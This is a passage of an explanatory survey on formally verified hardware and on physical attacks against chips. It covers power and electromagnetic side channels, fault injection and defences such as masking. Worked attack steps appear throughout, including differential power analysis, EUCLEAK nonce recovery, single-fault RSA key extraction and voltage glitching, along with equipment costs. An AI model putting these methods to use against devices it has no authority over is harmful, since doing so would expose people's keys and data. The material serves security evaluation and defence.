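*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) joins proofs of an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor. The system is a light bulb that people switch over a network. Bugs often arise where the developers of two layers make slightly different assumptions, and separate proofs cannot test for such mismatches. If the proofs of both layers use the same formal description of the boundary between them, a mismatch prevents the final theorem from being proved. According to a talk summary from PLDI, a programming-languages conference, the researchers also checked that their verified hardware and software each worked with a mainstream counterpart, which is some evidence that the description of the boundary was realistic.

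Knox (2022) and its successor Parfait (2024) apply the idea to hardware security modules, small computers that keep keys and perform a few operations with them. One of Parfait's examples, a device that signs certificates, consists of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of RTL. The proof shows that the device reveals nothing, even through timing, beyond what its specification permits, and that specification is 40 lines long, short enough for an evaluator to read. Lau and colleagues consider it a drawback that such proofs treat a specific program on a specific processor as one unit and provide no general method for verifying the parts separately. Their Granite proof was meant to supply one.

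All of these processors are simple. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) covers a much more complex design, with any number of cores that execute instructions out of order. AI agents wrote most of the proof. "Weak memory" means that one core may see another's writes in a different order from the program's, as real processors allow. The researchers and their agents built the hardware modules alongside the proof, so the theorem does not apply to any processor on sale. It does show that a full refinement proof is now possible for out-of-order execution on several cores.

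On the software side, the xv6 project produced nearly 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days, about eight times the length of seL4's first correctness proof. Tools generated about a fifth of those lines. Extending the xv6 theorem to a chip would require a proof that the chip's RTL refines the Sail model of RISC-V used in the xv6 proof.

### CHERI

CHERI is an extension to instruction sets that makes the hardware enforce memory bounds. An ordinary pointer is just an address, so a program that miscalculates one can read or overwrite unrelated data. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, each of which contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and the permitted kinds of access. Code can narrow these limits and permissions but never widen them. The processor checks them on every use, and a hidden tag prevents programs from forging a capability out of ordinary data.

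A program with a capability for a 16-byte table therefore cannot read byte 1,000, even if its programmer forgot the bounds check. Code with a full proof should never need this protection. It is most valuable for the unverified code that nearly always runs beside a verified kernel, because it limits how far the damage from one bug can spread.

Researchers have proved CHERI's guarantees at two levels. For Morello, Arm's research prototype, they proved that the instruction set gives code no way to acquire capabilities beyond those it can already reach. A chip could still implement the instruction set wrongly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) proves that the RTL of an open-source core for small devices obeys its instruction set. Taking each type of instruction in turn, the proof shows that it changes the registers exactly as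 the Sail specification requires. It also shows that nothing changes between instructions and that the processor sends the same outputs to memory as the specification does. Sail does not model an instruction cache, so the researchers separately verified the part of the processor that fetches instructions.

The market for CHERI hardware is still small. Codasip licenses a RISC-V processor design with CHERI, and SCI Semiconductor has announced microcontrollers based on CHERIoT. Mainstream phone, PC and server processors do not include CHERI. The 2025 proof covers only one CHERI design, so a buyer should ask which core and revision a product contains.

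### OpenTitan

A root of trust is a small chip or block of circuitry that holds a machine's keys and checks the first software to run. OpenTitan is an open-source design for such a chip, developed by the non-profit company lowRISC with Google and other partners. The chip maker Nuvoton began producing it in 2025.

OpenTitan is an open design whose main processor is Ibex. Several proofs concern versions of that core: LeaSyn's timing contracts, Parfait's certificate signer, and the refinement proof above, which covers a descendant with CHERI. Together they do not verify the whole OpenTitan chip, because they use different configurations of the core and the chip also contains encryption circuits, memory controllers and an internal network, where the faults between modules that worry Kunz and colleagues could arise.

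Openness still has value, since outsiders can look for bugs and attempt proofs that a closed design rules out. But T-Head published source code under the C910 chip's name, and a proof that this code was correct would not have covered the instructions behind GhostWrite.

### From RTL to a working chip

Hardware proofs normally cover the RTL, which engineers treat as the reference version of a chip, but not synthesis (the step from RTL to gates) or layout. Companies commonly use equivalence checkers to compare the gates with the RTL, but then somebody has to trust those programs too. Thomas and colleagues recommend testing finished chips even when the source is available, because a mistake introduced during synthesis does not appear in the RTL. Neither the proofs nor the equivalence checks show that the factory made the chip that the designers sent it.

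The proof also assumes that signals are clean ones and zeros that settle before each clock tick. Real signals behave this way only within limits of voltage, temperature and age. Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop chips sometimes requested too high a voltage, which over time raised the minimum voltage they needed and made them unstable, according to TechPowerUp. A correct refinement proof of the RTL would have stayed valid as the chips deteriorated. Different parts of a chip may also run on separate clocks, and Lau and colleagues say it is not clear how to extend their method to such designs.

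Firmware can introduce errors even when the core is correct. Some processors leave rare operations, such as writing to a misaligned address, to firmware that emulates the missing hardware. On one board with a SiFive processor, Thomas and colleagues found that a program writing 0 to such an address stored −1 instead. The core had handed the operation to the firmware as designed, but the firmware performed it incorrectly, so the machine as a whole violated its instruction set. An evaluator who relies on a hardware proof therefore needs to know which instructions the hardware executes and who verified the code that handles the rest.

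## Leaks through power use and electromagnetic emission

Power analysis recovers secrets from measurements of the electricity a chip uses. Electromagnetic analysis does the same with the fields produced by the chip's changing currents, which an attacker can pick up with a small loop of wire. Timing contracts cover neither kind of leak. Most of these attacks require the attacker to be near the chip, but sometimes software on the machine can take the measurements.

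### Why switching reveals data

A logic gate uses most of its power when its output changes. Switching from 0 to 1 charges a tiny capacitance C to the supply voltage V, which takes CV² of energy from the supply. Switching back to 0 drains that charge. A gate whose output stays the same uses very little power, so the power a register draws in a clock cycle depends on how many of its bits flip. Changing 0000 to 0001 flips one bit, and changing 0000 to 1111 flips four.

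The effect of a few bits is tiny compared with everything else a chip is doing. Differential power analysis, which Kocher, Jaffe and Jun introduced in 1999, extracts it statistically. The usual version today works like this:

1. The attacker records the power consumption of many encryptions with different known inputs. Each recording is a trace.
2. The attacker guesses a small part of the key and calculates, for each input, an intermediate value that depends only on that part.
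3. From the number of ones in that value, the attacker predicts which traces should show more power.
4. The attacker correlates the predictions with the measurements. The correct guess normally gives the highest correlation.
5. The attacker repeats this for the next part of the key.

In a toy example, a chip uses a 4-bit key with the value 6. It combines each input with the key by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and then replaces the result using a fixed table from PRESENT, a small cipher. Input 12 becomes 10, which the table turns into 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction is four ones.

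| Input | Measured power | Ones predicted if the key is 6 | Ones predicted if the key is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 12.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | 11.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Of the 16 possible keys, key 6 has the highest correlation, followed by key 15. The same method works on AES, the standard encryption algorithm, one byte at a time. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

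Real measurements are much noisier. A rule of thumb from the textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* (Mangard, Oswald and Popp, 2007) is that an attacker needs about

N ≈ 28 / ρ²

traces, where ρ is the correlation for the correct guess. A correlation of 0.1 requires 2,800 traces, and 0.01 requires 280,000. When noise dominates, ρ is inversely proportional to the noise amplitude, so doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces. That is a weak defence on its own, since a device that encrypts 100 times a second produces 280,000 traces in 47 minutes.

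### EUCLEAK

Secure elements are small chips designed to protect cryptographic keys even from someone who has the chip in hand. They are in bank cards, passports and YubiKeys, which are hardware tokens used to log in to websites. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci by exploiting a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, which makes the YubiKey's secure element.

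The YubiKey logs in by signing a challenge with an algorithm called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a fresh random number k, the nonce. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

Infineon's library calculated k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and duration depend on the value being inverted. The library first multiplied k by a random 32-bit mask as protection. Roche reconstructed the masked nonce from the electromagnetic signal of the individual divisions. The mask has only about four billion possible values, few enough to try them all, and a better search takes on the order of 65,000 steps.

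A YubiKey never reveals its private keys, so Roche first worked out the library's behaviour on a Feitian smartcard that had a similar chip and let him load keys of his choice. The project took two years, with long pauses. For the final attack, he opened the YubiKey, placed a probe above the chip and recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. Six of the recordings suited his method, and five of those gave him the private key. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly because he matched signal shapes by hand, and he estimates that automating this would cut the time to less than an hour.

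Roche puts the cost of his equipment at about €10,000. The YubiKey recordings used a better oscilloscope that adds about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. Either set-up is cheap for an attack on a secure element. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* puts the cost of its laser set-up at around $250,000.

Access is a bigger obstacle. The attacker has to take the token, open it and, to avoid notice, close it again and return it. Roche estimates that this takes less than an hour but did not develop a reliable way to reseal the case. According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), the attacker may also need the victim's username, password or PIN. Each successful attack clones the token for only one account, because the token keeps a separate key for each account. Yubico rated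 the flaw moderate, at 4.9 on the standard ten-point scale.

The most worrying fact for evaluators is that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, the international certification scheme, at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The specialist laboratories that carried out these evaluations had access to the source code. Such a certificate is good evidence that simple attacks will fail, but its guarantee is empirical, like that of a Rowhammer defence that has resisted every pattern tried.

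NinjaLab, Roche's company, lists all Infineon security microcontrollers that use the library as affected, including the TPM chips that protect the startup of many PCs. Roche demonstrated the full attack only on the YubiKey and the Feitian card. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that the company's iShield Key 1 is also affected. Infineon lengthened the mask to the size of the nonce. Yubico switched to its own library in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, but owners cannot update older tokens and Yubico offers no replacement programme. Roche still recommends using an affected token rather than none, since phishing is a far more common threat.

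Repeating the attack takes skill but no unusual tools. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a two-week attempt at the security company NCC Group with a probe handmade from thin coaxial cable. The probe captured the signal that leaks the nonce, but the team ran out of time before recovering a key.

Infineon's library could be proven to compute correct signatures and still have this flaw. A constant-time check would have found it, because the sequence of divisions depends on a secret. The methods that prove software free of timing leaks therefore also remove some electromagnetic leaks.

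### Constant-time code that amplifies the leak

For other leaks, the constant-time rules make matters worse. ECDSA implementations often process the nonce one bit at a time and swap two large numbers, a and b, depending on the bit. A branch would leak the bit through timing, so programmers write the swap like this:

```
mask  = 0 - bit
delta = (a XOR b) AND mask
a     = a XOR delta
b     = b XOR delta
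```

The same instructions run whether the secret bit is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the mask is all zeros and neither number changes. If it is 1, the mask is all ones and about half the bits of both numbers flip. On the curve that Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues studied in *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025), a swap rewrites 54 words of 64 bits each, so the value of a single secret bit determines whether roughly 1,700 stored bits flip.

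Researchers from Fraunhofer AISEC and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency attacked the OpenSSL library on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Fairphone 4. They trained a neural network on recordings with known nonces, then tried to read a whole nonce from one signature.

| Target | Nonce bits recovered from single signatures |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL on Raspberry Pi 4 | 496 to 517 of 521 |
| libgcrypt, with a countermeasure, on Raspberry Pi 4 | 207 to 235 of 255 |
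| OpenSSL on Fairphone 4, running Linux | 505 and 517 of 521 |
| OpenSSL on Fairphone 4, running Android | 387 and 416 of 521 |

Four wrong bits in unknown positions leave about three billion combinations, which a computer can search. The Android results are not enough to recover the key, because even 42 wrong bits would leave about 2^207 combinations, and existing methods for combining several signatures tolerate far fewer errors. Interference hid part of each Android recording. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suggest that the processor changed speed or another core was active. An attacker with better measurements might recover more bits.

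OpenSSL's and libgcrypt's developers don't claim that their libraries resist this kind of attack. Oberhansl and colleagues want certified secure elements in all smartphones. This is sensible even after EUCLEAK, because an ordinary phone processor has no physical countermeasures.

Newer algorithms are no safer from these attacks. Ledger's *The Hidden Risk of Side-Channel Attacks on Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports an attack on open-source code for the new quantum-resistant standards that needed only 40 electromagnetic traces. Ledger sells hardware wallets, so it has an interest in this claim, but it is well known that an algorithm's mathematics does not determine how much its implementation leaks.

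### Power measurements taken by software

Some power attacks need no probe. Intel processors measure their own energy use and expose the readings through an interface called RAPL, which Linux used to let any program read. In *PLATYPUS* (2021), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used these readings to extract keys from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which is supposed to protect a program even from a hostile operating system.

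RAPL updates too slowly to show individual instructions. But a hostile operating system can interrupt a protected program so that it attempts the same instruction over and over, until the energy readings reveal something about the data. The researchers recovered an RSA key in 100 minutes. Recovering an AES key took 26 to 277 hours, depending on the noise, even though the program used the processor's constant-time AES instructions. Linux now restricts the interface to administrators, and Intel's microcode update makes the readings less dependent on data when SGX is in use.

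Hertzbleed detects differences in power use through timing, without a power reading. Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within power and heat limits, so data that causes fewer bit flips can let the processor run faster. A constant-time program still takes the same number of cycles, but each cycle is shorter. Three billion cycles take 1 second at 3.00 GHz and 3.3 milliseconds less at 3.01 GHz, a difference an attacker can measure over a network.

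Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hertzbleed* (2022) on SIKE, then a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. They sent a server chosen messages that made its calculation keep producing zeros if their guess about the next key bit was right. Computing with zeros uses less power, so the processor ran faster and the server answered slightly sooner. They recovered full keys from two constant-time implementations in 36 and 89 hours. Mathematicians broke SIKE weeks after the disclosure, but the frequency effect does not depend on that algorithm.

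The theorem about Salsa20 on the Granite core remains true despite Hertzbleed, because it covers the number of clock cycles, not how long each one lasts. An operator can close the gap by fixing the frequency, but this slows the processor considerably. A kernel with time protection would also need a fixed frequency, because otherwise one domain's power use could change the speed of the next. Removing access to power sensors is easier, particularly on a small kernel that never has to expose them. Other readings may also leak information. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used AI agents to find 39 previously unreported ways for an ordinary iPhone app to measure system activity, though they did not study power.

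### Neural networks

Companies spend millions of dollars training AI models, so the weights (the numbers learned in training) are worth stealing. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used correlation analysis to read weights from an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose graphics processor has no lid over the silicon. They guessed a weight instead of a key and used the known inputs to predict how many register bits would flip.

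Researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network. Their paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, while the earlier BarraCUDA attack needed millions. The improvement came from modelling all 32 threads that run in step on the processor instead of just one. To keep the guessing manageable, the researchers set most inputs to zero, which an attacker cannot always do.

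Extracting a large language model would be much harder. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has about a billion weights, and Horvath and colleagues calculate that recovering a single weight could take up to 2^44 guesses. They suggest that the realistic target is a public model that a company has customised by training a small set of extra weights. They also used an antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, to detect leakage from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model. However, detecting that a signal depends on a weight is much easier than working out the weight's value.

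Stealing a model's output is easier than stealing the model itself. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B. Before choosing each token (a word or part of one), the model multiplies its internal state by a matrix with a row for every token in its vocabulary. This takes 22.5 milliseconds at the clock speed they used, which is long enough to record in detail. Their classifier was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was producing.

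A second version of the attack estimated the model's internal state itself, so it could rank words absent from its training recordings. The right token had a median rank of 54 out of about 128,000. The researchers could also reconstruct the general meaning of the user's prompt from the same estimate. They made the task easier by fixing the processor's frequency and having the model output the target word at a known position. Still, people often run a model locally to keep their conversations private, and no proof about the software would prevent this leak.

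### Displays and isolated computers

Video cables and screens emit radio signals that repeat with every frame, so an eavesdropper can average out the noise. In *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), Kuhn read text from a laptop 10 metres away, through two offices and three plasterboard walls. The attack needed no malware on the laptop, and encryption does not prevent it because a screen has to show readable text.

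Malware can also make a computer transmit data by radio, even if the machine is air-gapped (has no network connection). In *AirHopper* (2014), Guri and colleagues sent data by displaying patterns that made the video cable emit FM radio signals. A phone 1 to 7 metres away received 13 to 60 bytes per second. In *RAMBO* (2024), Guri used memory accesses instead and reached 1,000 bits per second at up to about 3 metres, with slower rates at up to 7 metres.

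At 1,000 bits per second, a 4,096-bit key takes about four seconds to send, but a gigabyte takes three months. The attacker also has to get the malware onto the machine and put a receiver nearby. A verified kernel makes the first step harder. But if a malicious program gets in, the kernel cannot easily stop it from transmitting, because the program only has to use its own memory. Time protection does not cover this channel either, since the receiver is outside the machine.

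### Masking

The main defence inside a chip is masking, which splits each secret s into d + 1 shares whose XOR is s. All but one of the shares are random, and any d shares together are independent of s. With two shares, a secret bit of 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, with equal probability. The chip then computes on the shares without recombining them.

XOR is easy, because the chip can work on each share separately. For the AND of two secret bits a and b, split into a₀, a₁ and b₀, b₁, it needs all four products of shares and a fresh random bit r:

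c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ r

c₁ = ((r ⊕ a₀b₁) ⊕ a₁b₀) ⊕ a₁b₁

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. The two r's cancel, so c₀ ⊕ c₁ equals ab, but each output share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Ishai, Sahai and Wagner gave such schemes a formal basis in *Private Circuits* (2003). In their probing model, the attacker picks any d wires and reads their exact values. A proof shows that the values on any d wires have the same probability distribution whatever the secret is. Tools such as maskVerif can check this automatically for small circuits.

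A real attacker gets noisy measurements of every wire rather than exact values of d wires. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust proved in *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014) that security in the probing model carries over to this setting if there is enough noise and the wires leak independently. The attacker must then combine d + 1 noisy measurements, which multiplies the noise. The table gives approximate figures for noise with 100 times the variance of the signal.

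| Shares | Products per AND | Random bits per AND | Traces needed, relative to no masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 10,000 |

The overhead of the defence grows with the square of the number of shares, while the attacker's effort grows exponentially. But if there is little noise, the attacker can read all the shares and combine them.

### Glitches and transitions

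The probing model assumes that each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times, and a wire may briefly take other values, called glitches. If r arrives late in the calculation of c₁ and its wire still holds 0, the circuit briefly computes a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁, which equals ab ⊕ a₀b₀. Since a₀b₀ is 1 a quarter of the time, this value is 1 with probability 1/4 if ab is 0 and 3/4 if ab is 1, so a single probe on that wire gives information about the secret. In 2005, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald successfully attacked masked AES chips by exploiting glitches.

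Software has a related problem with transitions. If a processor overwrites one share with the other in the same register, the bits that flip are s₀ ⊕ s₁, which is the secret. A careful programmer can avoid this in the registers that the instruction set describes, but two shares may still pass in succession through a hidden buffer between the processor's pipeline stages. Balasch and colleagues showed in 2014 that transitions can halve the number of probes a masked program withstands.

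Hardware designers can keep glitches from combining all the shares of a secret by making sure that no block of logic between registers receives all of them. Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen proposed this method, called threshold implementations, in 2006. Newer proofs extend the probing model so that one probe also reveals every value that could contribute to a glitch or transition on its wire.

A proof that masking protects software has to include the processor. *Coco* (Gigerl, Hadzic and colleagues, 2021) checks a masked program against the gates of an Ibex core, cycle by cycle, to see whether any gate could combine all the shares of a secret. The unmodified core could do this in several places, including the logic that selects which register to read. The researchers changed the core slightly, set rules for programmers and verified masked programs running on it.

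*Power Contracts* (Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues, 2022) splits that work into two proofs, as leakage contracts do for timing. A power contract lists which values each instruction may combine in the power signal. One proof shows that the gates of the Ibex core combine no other values, and the other shows that the program is safe under the contract. A manufacturer could therefore publish a power contract without disclosing its design.

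This is the most complete answer so far to power analysis, but it applies to a small core with a two-stage pipeline. It also assumes that neighbouring wires do not influence each other, which depends on the layout rather than the gates, so measuring the finished chip is still necessary.

### Shielding and distance

Metal shielding and distance weaken the signal without any change to the chip. Very close to a small current loop, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance there cuts the signal to an eighth, so the attacker needs about 64 times as many traces if the noise stays the same. Farther away, where the field travels as a radio wave, doubling the distance halves the signal and quadruples the number of traces needed.

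In the Fairphone experiments, the metal lids over the chip almost completely blocked the signals the attack relied on, and the touchscreen and casing blocked them altogether. Attacks on older phones had worked with a probe resting on the case, but Oberhansl and colleagues had to take the phone apart. A victim who keeps hold of the phone is therefore fairly safe from this particular attack.

Anyone who has the device can remove its shielding, so shielding can't replace masking in a bank card or a stolen phone. Shielding is more useful in a building with controlled access, where it also blocks signals from displays and malware from reaching the outside. Cables also need filters, because signals can leave through the power supply. Shielding and filters don't stop PLATYPUS or Hertzbleed, because these attacks use measurements taken through software or over the network.

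Tests of a shield should also consider attackers who transmit signals. *Injected and Leaked (2026)* describes inducing leakage by directing electromagnetic signals at a device, so a device that leaks little on its own may leak more under attack.

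## Forced faults and taps on the memory bus

Fault injection disturbs a chip at a chosen moment so that it computes wrongly. The machine then no longer follows its instruction set specification, so theorems about the software no longer apply. Power and electromagnetic analysis, by contrast, only measure a machine that is working properly. An attacker with physical access can also tap the wires between the processor and its memory. These taps are now a serious problem for trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX.

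### How a glitch changes a result

In every clock cycle, signals leave one set of registers, pass through logic gates and must reach the next set before the next clock tick. Suppose the slowest path takes 0.8 nanoseconds and the cycle lasts 1 nanosecond. A dip in the supply voltage slows the gates. If the delay grows by 30%, the signal takes 1.04 nanoseconds, and the register may store an old or half-finished value. An attacker who controls the clock can get the same result by making it tick after 0.7 nanoseconds.

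An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil causes a similar disturbance in the part of the chip beneath it. A laser is more precise. Its light frees charge in the silicon, which can briefly switch on a few transistors and flip a single stored bit.

When a fault puts the wrong value in a data register, the program continues with bad data. When it corrupts the current instruction, the processor executes a different one, often with no useful effect, so the program in effect skips a step. If that step is the jump that rejects a wrong password, the program accepts the password. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so attackers typically try thousands of times with slightly different timing and strength.

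### One faulty RSA signature

An RSA signature on a message m is s = m^d mod N, where d is the private key and N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone can check it with the public exponent e, because s^e mod N equals m. Many programs compute the signature about four times faster by working separately modulo p and modulo q and combining the halves with the Chinese remainder theorem. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997) that an error in one half can expose the key. Arjen Lenstra then found that a single faulty signature is enough.

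Take p = 11, q = 13, N = 143, e = 7, d = 103 and the message 2.

1. The device calculates 2^103 mod 11 = 8 and 2^103 mod 13 = 11.
2. The only number below 143 with these two remainders is 63, the correct signature. As a check, 63^7 mod 143 = 2.
3. In another run, a fault flips the last bit of the second remainder, changing 11 (1011 in binary) to 10 (1010). The combined signature is now 140.
4. The attacker calculates 140^7 mod 143 = 101 and subtracts the message, which leaves 99.
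5. The greatest common divisor of 99 and 143 is 11, which is p. Dividing 143 by 11 gives q.

The method works because the faulty signature is still correct modulo 11 but not modulo 13, so the difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 13. With primes of realistic size, the last step still takes a fraction of a second. The attacker must know the exact number the device signed, so padding the message with random data the attacker cannot learn blocks this simple version.

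The attack also works when the fault is accidental. In *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (2023), Ryan, He and colleagues used an extension of this method to recover 189 private keys from signatures that servers had miscomputed. The standard remedy is for the device to check each signature before releasing it. In this example, the check would give 101 instead of 2, and the device would withhold the signature unless the attacker used a second fault to skip the check.

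### Faults caused by software

Processors let software adjust their clock and voltage to save energy, and an unsafe combination causes the same timing failure as a glitch. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used kernel code on a Nexus 6 phone to set the clock frequency too high for the voltage while protected code was running in TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment. They extracted an encryption key and made TrustZone accept code they had signed themselves. The general remedy is for hardware or trusted firmware to refuse unsafe combinations.

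*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) lowered the voltage of Intel processors through an undocumented interface. The researchers recovered RSA and AES keys from SGX, using the calculation above for the RSA key. Intel released updates that lock the interface. It also changed attestation, the chip's signed statement about the hardware and software it is running, to show whether a machine has the updates.

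That stopped attacks from software but not from someone who could open the computer's case. In *VoltPillager* (2021), Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues attached a board costing about $30 to the wires that carry commands to the voltage regulator, and repeated the attacks. Intel replied that opening the case was outside SGX's threat model.

CLKSCREW and Plundervolt both need kernel privileges, so a verified kernel that denies ordinary programs access to the clock and voltage controls stops them from carrying out these attacks. Ordinary programs can still cause Rowhammer faults, which don't require those controls. Software-controlled voltage mainly threatens people who don't trust the kernel, such as a cloud provider's customers.

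### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi designed the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller, to resist fault attacks. It has glitch detectors and a redundancy coprocessor. The coprocessor delays instructions, checks that program steps happen in sequence and validates important values (Muench, 2025). Raspberry Pi and the security-training company Hextree then invited the public to extract a 128-bit secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, where it was protected by secure boot and a read lock. The prize was $10,000 at first and later $20,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

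Four entrants succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reports that each received the full $20,000 and that Hextree, working outside the competition, also got past the memory's protection.

| Attacker | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage glitch | Re-enabled "permanently disabled" cores and their debug port |
| Marius Muench | Voltage pulses | Made the chip reboot into code at a chosen address |
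| Kévin Courdesses | Laser, with the package opened | Corrupted one instruction in the signature check |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam and voltage-contrast imaging | Read the stored bits from the silicon, with no fault at all |
| Hextree | Two faults in one run | Bypassed the read lock |

Voltage glitching takes little more than a fast switch and a programmable timer, which hobbyists can afford. A focused ion beam is an instrument found in semiconductor laboratories, but attackers can rent time on one. Laser set-ups vary widely in price, up to professional ones as expensive as Ledger Donjon's.

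The skill needed for these attacks was harder to come by than the equipment. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* quotes one winner who spent several months on the work and hit many dead ends. Owners can block the forced reboot by permanently setting a flag that disables the feature behind it, provided their own software does not need that feature. No such setting helps against someone who can image the memory cells. Raspberry Pi has since hardened the design and opened a second challenge, whose deadline it extended (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2 into extra time*).

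### Countermeasures

The simplest defence is to perform important operations twice and compare the results. Suppose a glitch skips a check once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker can make ten attempts per second. The attacker will get past a single check in about 100 seconds on average. If the program checks twice and the attacker needs two independent faults in the same run, the chance per attempt falls to one in a million and the average time rises to about 28 hours. This is a big improvement, but it doesn't guarantee protection against someone who has stolen the device and can keep trying.

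Under the usual hardware model assumed in software proofs, a duplicated check can never fail once the first has passed, so it is dead code. An optimising compiler may delete it, and a proof of functional correctness holds with or without it. Even a verified compiler could remove this defence without invalidating its own correctness proof.

Lockstep cores duplicate the computation in hardware. Two copies of the processor run the same program, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Designers often run the second copy a few cycles behind the first, so that one disturbance hits them at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

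Sensors detect the disturbance itself, such as an abnormal voltage, an irregular clock or light. Each sensor detects only disturbances that reach its location and exceed its threshold, and a laser aimed at a few transistors may not change the supply voltage enough to trigger one. Attackers usually aim lasers at the back of the chip because metal wiring covers the front. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back into the silicon.

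Encoding makes small errors recognisable. If a program stores "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, one flipped bit turns a refusal into an acceptance. If it stores them as 10100101 and 01011010, an attacker has to flip all eight bits, and any other pattern triggers an alarm. Encoded control flow applies the same idea to the order of execution. Each block of code updates a running value, so skipping a block makes the final value differ from the one the correct path would produce, and the program checks for that difference.

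### Proofs of resistance to k faults

Engineers can prove that such defences work, provided they first define a fault. Let C(x) be the correct output of a circuit for input x, and let C_F(x) be its output when a set of faults F occurs. The circuit resists k faults if, for every x and every F containing at most k faults,

C_F(x) = C(x), or the circuit raises an alarm

Rauzy and Guilley (2014) applied this approach to RSA in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*. They found many attacks on Shamir's countermeasure and proved that the one by Aumüller and colleagues resists any one fault in their model. It resists two faults only against a weaker attacker.

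For hardware, the proof should cover the gates as well as the RTL, because synthesis tools remove redundant logic just as compilers remove redundant checks. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues used *SYNFI* (2022), which analyses the gates after synthesis, to find weaknesses in OpenTitan's encryption block. They designed countermeasures and contributed them to the project.

In *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (2024), Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues divided a processor into parts and showed that a single fault cannot spread between them undetected, which lets the proof cover runs of any length. They used this method to verify OpenTitan's lockstep defence against single bit flips. They also found a weakness in OpenTitan's register file, the small memory that holds the processor's registers, and proved that their repair works.

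How strong an attacker the number k represents depends on what counts as one fault. In the OpenTitan proof, one fault is one flipped bit. A voltage dip affects the whole chip and can change dozens of bits at once, so a single cheap glitch may flip far more bits than a proof with k = 1 covers. A laser spot may cover several neighbouring cells, and which cells are neighbours depends on the layout, which a list of gates does not contain.

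Choosing a larger k also assumes that each extra fault makes the attack harder. This is reasonable if the attacker has to hit two distant places within nanoseconds, but much less so if repeating the same pulse a microsecond later also defeats the second check. Hextree's two-fault attack is a warning against relying on this assumption. k also limits only the faults in one run, so if the chip simply restarts after each alarm, the attacker can try as many times as they like. An evaluator should ask for the fault model and the measurements behind it before considering the value of k.

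### Five attacks on encrypted memory

Cloud servers offer trusted execution environments so that customers do not have to trust the provider. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Before sending any secrets, a customer checks an attestation that includes a measurement, or digest, of the software the processor loaded. A customer who runs a verified stack on a rented server depends on this attestation to know that the server is running the verified binary.

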